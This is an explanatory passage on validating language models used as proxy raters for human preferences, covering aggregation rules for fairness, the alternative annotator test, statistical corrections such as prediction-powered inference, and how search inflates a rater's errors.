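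The model answered 72% to 75% of the comparisons correctly. The resulting timetables were worth 19% more to students than those based on the form alone. When students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14%. These students were also simulated, and every course had unlimited places. Unlike a bidder, a student cannot correct the model after writing the paragraph. But the form provides the starting estimate, so the model's answers adjust the student's own report instead of replacing it.

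The researchers also tested how accurate the answers need to be, by replacing the model with simulated answers that contained random errors.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Change in the timetable's value |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random errors | 70% | +26.5% |
| Simulated, random errors | 60% | +4.3% |
| Simulated, random errors | 55% | −14.2% |
| Language model | about 72% | +19.3% |

Soumalias and colleagues prove that any accuracy above 50% is enough in principle, yet at 55% the students would have been better off without the proxy. Students also gained less from the language model than from a proxy with random errors and slightly lower accuracy. The margins of error just overlap, so this could be chance, but we would expect the same result if the model's mistakes were systematic. For instance, a model that misinterprets what a student means by "close together" repeats the mistake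 each time.

### Four groups in one prompt

In the four-group test described earlier, Parashar and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a single prompt for the power grid plan that balanced the groups' values fairly. Dropping Cost from the utility operator's list moved the search from cheap plans that served rural areas poorly to expensive plans that served them well.

In the original prompt, two groups list Cost and two list Priority. After the deletion, only the market operator lists Cost. A rater that weighs each metric by how many groups mention it would be expected to shift this way, and the researchers explain the shift in much the same terms. A rater that protects the worst-off group would have had little reason to change its choice, because the market operator cares only about Cost and loses as much from an expensive plan as before.

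Counting mentions gives a lot of influence to whoever draws up the list of stakeholders. The policymaker and the community advocate both name only Fairness and Priority. Merging them would halve the mentions of Priority, and splitting the market operator into two companies would add a mention of Cost, without changing anyone's views. The prompt also doesn't specify how large each group is or how strongly it feels, and rural customers appear only through an advocate.

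### Three plans, three winners

Even complete information about the groups would not settle what "balancing fairly" means. Suppose three groups score three plans from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 2 |

Plan A wins by majority, since groups 1 and 2 both prefer it to plans B and C. Plan C has the highest total score. Plan B is best for the worst-off group, which scores 4 under that plan, compared with 1 or 2 under the others. People could defend each plan as a fair balance, so telling the model to balance fairly leaves it to choose the rule. Someone who sees only the winning plan can't tell which rule produced it.

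The total is also reliable only if a point means the same to every group, and group 3 may simply use more of the scale. Halving its scores to correct for this changes the totals to 12.5 for A, 12 for B and 11 for C, which moves C from first place to last. The majority result stays the same, because halving a group's scores doesn't change which plan it prefers. However, that result doesn't reflect how much group 3 stands to lose, and it depends on counting each group equally. If more than half of all customers belong to group 3, a vote among customers would choose C.

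Majority voting can also produce circular preferences. If one group ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As with the grid user's threshold rule, no latent utility fits these majority preferences.

An evaluator can avoid handing this decision to the model by running a separate proxy for each group and combining the answers in ordinary code. The proxies would need to score the plans, or at least compare them, and the code would apply a rule that anyone can read. With four groups, this takes four times as many questions. People can still dispute the rule, but they can see how each group fared and which rule decided between them.

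### Many people behind one label

A separate proxy for each group still treats that group as one person. "Rural customers" might include a dairy farmer who can't milk without power and a pensioner who worries mainly about the bill. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges matched average ratings but missed differences between groups and between individuals. *Who Gets the Kidney?* cites evidence that models exaggerate majorities. Consistent with this, the models it tested rarely gave a minority answer.

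Such flattening can change the outcome. Suppose three groups of 100 people choose between plans X and Y. The first two groups each prefer X by 51 to 49, and the third prefers Y by 90 to 10. If each proxy outputs only its group's favourite, X wins by two groups to one, even though 188 of the 300 people prefer Y.

The proxies could report percentages instead of favourites, which would show that the first two groups are almost evenly divided. But the percentages would have to be accurate. If a model exaggerated those narrow majorities to 80 to 20, X would appear to have 170 supporters instead of 112, and the wrong plan would still win.

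## How should the proxy be tested before it is relied on?

Suppose a power company wants a proxy rater to judge 5,000 pairs of plans on behalf of its rural customers, and can afford to put a few hundred of those pairs to the customers themselves. The stability checks described earlier come first, because they need no human answers. If the rater passes them, the company can compare it with people in six steps:

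1. Decide what the proxy should reproduce: a stated rule, one person's choices, the split of opinion among customers, or the view they would reach on reflection.
2. Decide whose judgments count, and recruit those people.
3. Choose the comparisons, with plenty of contested cases among them.
4. Have several people answer each comparison without seeing the proxy's choice.
5. Let people answer "cannot decide", and give the proxy the same option.
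6. Compare the proxy's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, overall and within each group of customers.

If the target is an exact rule, the company can run it as code instead of recruiting anyone. But if it is the considered view of customers, those customers need to discuss the issues before they answer.

The company should settle the first two steps and a pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise it can adjust the target to fit the proxy, for example by deciding afterwards that it only wanted the majority's verdict.

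Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using experts' judgments whenever possible. That makes sense for one of their tasks, describing skin lesions, but here the experts are the customers themselves. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to raters from minority groups. This weighting changes what counts as a correct answer, so it too needs to be in the plan from the start.

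### Finding the hard comparisons

A random sample of pairs may consist mostly of easy ones, so the company could take half of its sample at random and the other half from pairs in which the cheaper plan serves rural districts worse. A small pilot with customers would show which of these pairs divide people. Pairs on which several models disagree are also worth including, but they can't be the only source of hard pairs, because the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* often gave nearly unanimous answers where people were split.

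Oversampling hard cases distorts the overall agreement figure, but weighting each type of case by its share in actual use easily corrects this. Suppose the proxy matches the majority on 96% of easy pairs and 55% of contested ones, and a fifth of the pairs in actual use are contested. Its overall agreement is then 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 55%, or about 88%. The company should still report the 55% for contested pairs separately.

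The number of people needed per comparison depends on how divided they are. If 95% of customers prefer one plan, the majority of three randomly chosen customers will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the split is 60 to 40, a majority of three will be wrong 35% of the time, and even a majority of 25 will be wrong 15% of the time. A small panel's majority is therefore a poor standard for judging the proxy on contested cases. Comparing the proxy's percentages with people's over many such pairs is more informative than marking each answer right or wrong.

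### When either plan would do

A 60–40 split can also mean very different things. Of a hundred customers, 60 might find only plan 1 acceptable and 40 only plan 2. Or 20 might find only plan 1 acceptable, while the other 80 would accept either and choose at random. If half of those 80 choose plan 1, the split is again 60–40. In the first case each plan has many opponents, but in the second nobody objects to plan 1.

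Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study *rating indeterminacy*, where a single rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. This is different from raters disagreeing with one another. They prove that when raters must pick one answer, their choices cannot show how many people find each answer acceptable unless the instructions specify what to do when several are acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to add a clearly defined "Tie" or "Maybe" option. Failing that, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable, called a *response set*.

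The format of the question can affect which model looks best. In 11 rating tasks with nine models, choosing a model by its agreement with forced choices led to results up to 31% worse than choosing it by response sets. In an example about toxic comments from an early version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models by forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first by response sets.

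These figures depend on how often people who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this rate, and they varied it over the range they had measured in the models. The rankings therefore show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. Someone who already has forced choices can find out by collecting both kinds of answer for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 items were almost as useful as complete data.

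For the grid, a single "cannot decide" option may be too vague, because it combines customers who would accept either plan with those who need to know whether the hospital stays connected. The company could instead offer "either is acceptable", "neither is acceptable" and "I need more information". If many customers choose "I need more information", the problem is in the metrics, and a better rater won't fix it.

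### Could the model take one person's place?

An agreement figure doesn't come with a pass mark. Calderon and colleagues supply one by testing whether the model would do about as well as another human rater. Their *alternative annotator test* needs at least three people who have answered the same comparisons, and 50 to 100 comparisons are usually enough. With three customers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, it works as follows:

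1. Leave out Ana, and use Ben's and Chloe's answers as the reference.
2. On each comparison, score the model by the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer, and score Ana in the same way.
3. Work out how often the model scores at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana scores at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin from Ana's figure, because her answers cost more than the model's. Then test whether the model's figure is higher by more than chance would explain.
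5. Repeat with Ben left out, then Chloe, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that 100 comparisons give these results, with a margin of 10 points:

| Person left out | Model scores at least as well | Person scores at least as well | Person's figure minus the margin | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 86% | 80% | 70% | Yes |
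| Ben | 84% | 78% | 68% | Yes |
| Chloe | 78% | 88% | 78% | No |

The model wins against two of the three, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues compare models by averaging the figures in the second column. The average here is 83%.

Choosing the margin means judging how much accuracy to give up for savings. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points when the human raters are experts, 15 for trained workers such as students, and 10 for crowdworkers. Almost every model they tested failed with margins under 5 points and passed with margins over 30, so the choice of margin can determine whether a model passes. A company that wants to save money has a reason to choose a large margin.

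They tested six 2024 models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. For skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. A proxy might similarly do well on plans that differ in cost and badly on plans that differ in who loses power.

### How a bad rater can pass

The alternative annotator test is less demanding when most of the comparisons in its sample are easy. In the earlier example, 95% of people agree on each of 80 easy comparisons, and people split 60–40 on each of 20 contested ones. A rater that sided with the majority on every easy comparison and with the minority on every contested one would agree with a randomly chosen person 84% of the time, while two randomly chosen people would agree with each other 83% of the time. With three people and a 10-point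 margin, this rater would usually pass the test.

On 100 contested comparisons alone, the proxy would agree with a random person 40% of the time, while two people would agree with each other 52% of the time. That gap is larger than the margin, so the proxy would almost always fail the test. The company should therefore test contested cases separately.

Even then, the test can't easily detect a rater that guesses at random on those cases. Random guesses would agree with a randomly chosen person 50% of the time, just two points below the human figure, and detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of comparisons. Asking more people about each comparison is more useful, because it shows which way the majority leans.

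Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal rater under their test always gives the majority's answer. Such a rater suits a company that wants the majority's verdict, but not one that wants to know how opinion is split.

### Different people, different groups

Few customers will answer a hundred comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test in which different people can answer different comparisons. For each comparison, the program draws three human answers, then swaps one for the model's. It measures agreement in the all-human panels and in the mixed ones, and repeats this on many resampled sets of comparisons. The model passes if swapping in its answers does not reduce agreement by more than a small margin.

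Agreement is scored so that 1 means everyone always agrees and 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06. Agreement in the mixed panels then has to stay above 0.34, with some room for sampling error.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The outcome depended mostly on the task, so a model's general reputation as a good judge is weak evidence that it will suit a new task. One dataset, of everyday images, had known correct labels. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people on it passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where a right answer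 exists, but fairness judgments have no such labels.

Passing the test is meaningless when people agree very little with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. The most contested comparisons may well fall below 0.2. The company can then report how people split, but it has no shared verdict to compare the proxy against.

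A panel that includes a model's answers can also agree more than a panel of people. On a collection of ethical judgments about real-life anecdotes, swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45. This helps if the goal is to find the shared verdict, but it loses some of the range of opinion, which is a problem if the model is supposed to represent that range. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that fails a model for raising agreement in this way.

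Pooling everyone's answers can hide a group whose judgments the model matches poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew raters from the whole pool. They then ran the test separately for 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in every group, and the other three failed for Latinx raters. This kind of test needs at least three answers per comparison from each group, so testing four groups of customers on 100 comparisons requires at least 1,200 answers.

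### Correcting the total

A proxy that makes mistakes can still be useful for estimating an overall figure, as long as a human sample shows what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose the proxy compares plans from system A with plans from system B and prefers A's in 70% of comparisons. Human checks show that when people prefer A, the proxy picks A 85% of the time, and when people prefer B, it picks B 75% of the time. Then:

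Corrected share = (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

Working forwards confirms the answer. If people prefer A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the proxy picks A in 85% of those 75, or about 64. It also picks A by mistake in a quarter of the other 25, or about 6, for a total of 70.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model raters in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that the direction of the bias depends on the true figure. With the error rates in the example, the proxy understates support for A when people prefer A in more than 62.5% of comparisons, and overstates it below that. If people preferred A in 30%, the proxy's figure would be 43%.

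Lee and colleagues assume that each comparison has one human verdict, with any disagreement already resolved. The 75% is therefore the share of comparisons in which the human verdict is A, not the share of people who prefer A. No correction of this kind can recover how people were split if the human data record only one verdict per comparison.

The formula is unreliable for a weak rater. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it on the condition that the two rates do not add up to 1. If a rater's answers are unrelated to people's, the rates do add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. If they add up to 1.1, a one-point error in the proxy's share moves the corrected figure by ten points.

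The correction also fails when the rater detects none of the cases it is meant to flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of conversational agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction could only return zero or less because it had no detections to scale up.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines a further risk in comparing two systems, which is that the rater's error rates may differ between them. Suppose people prefer planner X's plans to the current ones in 60% of comparisons and planner Y's in 65%. The proxy's two rates are 85% and 75% for X, as before, but 75% and 80% for Y. It will favour X's plans 61% of the time and Y's 56%, which puts the planners in the wrong order. Correcting both with X's rates gives 60% and 51%, which makes the mistake larger.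 The company therefore needs a separate human sample for each planner.

### How many human answers does this save?

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general correction. It also works for ratings on a scale, and its basic formula is simple:

Corrected average = proxy's average over all comparisons + average of (human answer − proxy's answer) over the checked comparisons

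Suppose the proxy picks A in 70% of 5,000 comparisons, and people judge a random sample of 200 of them. In that sample, people prefer A 76% of the time and the proxy picks it 71% of the time. Adding this 5-point difference to the proxy's 70% gives a corrected estimate of 75% for all 5,000 comparisons.

The company could also use the 200 human answers alone. The table shows how precise each method would be if people truly prefer A in 75% of comparisons and the proxy has the error rates above.

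| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| 200 human answers alone | ± 6.0 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ± 9.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the proxy's answers at about half weight | ± 5.0 points |

Here, adding 5,000 answers from the proxy to 200 answers from people contributes almost nothing, and with Rogan and Gladen's correction the result is less precise than the human answers alone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen method can be less precise than its rivals. They prefer it because it stays accurate when the share of preferences for A differs between the checked comparisons and the rest, as long as the error rates are the same. Prediction-powered inference can become biased under those conditions. They also show that using human answers alone is sometimes better.

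Halving the weight of the proxy's answers helps because an imperfect proxy adds noise as well as information. With the weight halved, 200 human answers combined with the proxy's give an estimate about as precise as 290 human answers alone. To halve the number of human answers needed, the proxy's answers would have to correlate with people's at about 0.71, but in this example the correlation is 0.57.

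Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a more general limit in 2024 ("LLM as judge won't beat twice the data"). If a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The limit doesn't apply neatly to power plans, which aren't right or wrong in the way a test answer is. A very accurate proxy can also reduce the number needed much further. If both rates were 95%, the 200 human answers would be as informative as about 750 without the proxy. But a proxy is likely to reach 95% mainly on easy comparisons, where the company least needs people's answers.

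### What a search does to errors

These corrections apply to an average over many comparisons, but SEED-SET searches for individual plans with high ratings, so the rater's errors matter more.

Suppose each plan's rating is its true value to customers plus an error. Both have an average of zero and the same variance, both follow a bell curve, and they are independent of each other. A plan with a rating of 2.0 then has an expected true value of only 1.0, because a high rating is as likely to come from a lucky error as from a good plan. In general,

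Expected true value = rating × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the errors had only a quarter of the variance of the true values, the same plan would have an expected true value of 1.6.

The gap grows as the search gets longer. If both variances are 1, the best-rated of ten plans will have an average rating of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. The best-rated of 1,000 will average a rating of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The longer search finds a better plan, but the rating overstates its value by about twice as much. The truly best plan among the 1,000 would have an average value of about 3.2.

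SEED-SET's program smooths out much of the random error, so the halving is too pessimistic for one-off slips. But smoothing doesn't remove a mistake the rater makes about a whole class of similar plans. If GPT-4o overrates plans with extreme Priority scores, the expected-utility term in Parashar and colleagues' scoring rule will tend to steer the search towards those plans.

A check on randomly chosen pairs could easily miss plans that the proxy overrates. If the proxy overrates one plan in a hundred, 200 random pairs will include only about four such plans, yet all ten of the search's top plans might be overrated. The human sample must therefore include plans that the search selected. The company could pair each top plan with one that the search rated as average, and ask customers to choose without telling them which is which. If the fitted utilities predict that customers will choose the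 top plan 90% of the time, but customers choose it only 60% of the time, the utilities overstate the top plan's advantage.

### When to test again

When the company changes the model or the prompt, it can run the new version on the comparisons that people have already answered. This costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to skip it, even after a minor update. The form of the prompt can matter a good deal. In tests by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 29% of its datasets when prompted to reason step by step, and on 53% when a vote across three kinds of prompt decided its answers.

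However, trying many prompts and keeping the best is also a search, and it inflates the chosen prompt's score in the same way. When Omar and colleagues let each model use its best-performing prompt, the number of combinations that passed rose from 71 to 95 out of 201, and some of that increase may be luck. A company that has tuned its prompt on one set of human answers needs a fresh set for the final test.

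Human answers from one population are of little use for testing the proxy on another. A proxy that passed with rural customers in one region still has to be tested with city tenants, and with rural customers elsewhere who pay twice as much for power. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each setting separately and reporting how many the model passes. The proxy also needs a new test when the company adds a metric or starts comparing a new kind of plan. Customers' views may shift too, for example after a bad winter, so it makes sense to repeat part of the human sample from time to time.

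### When to pass a case to people

A proxy can pass overall and still judge some comparisons poorly, and the human sample can help identify them. Suppose the proxy gives the same answer in both orders on 160 of 200 comparisons and matches the human majority on 144 of those, or 90%. On the other 40, its answer changes when the order is swapped. If the proxy is asked again and one answer is taken for each of these, it matches the majority on only 22, or 55%. That is barely better than chance, so the company should pass cases like these to customers.

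With the same proportions, that would mean 1,000 of the 5,000 comparisons. If this is too many, the company can start with those that affect which plan ranks first, since an error in comparing the 300th and 301st plans does no harm. People should also judge pairs on which proxies for different groups disagree, pairs that resemble the ones customers found hardest, and plans whose metrics fall outside the range of the human sample.

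Models often give confident, consistent answers to questions that divide people, so checking only the cases where the proxy's answers vary will miss some of those that most need human judgment. The company can catch some of these by also sending customers a random sample of the cases with stable answers, perhaps one in fifty. That is 80 of the remaining 4,000, few enough to check every time it uses the proxy.
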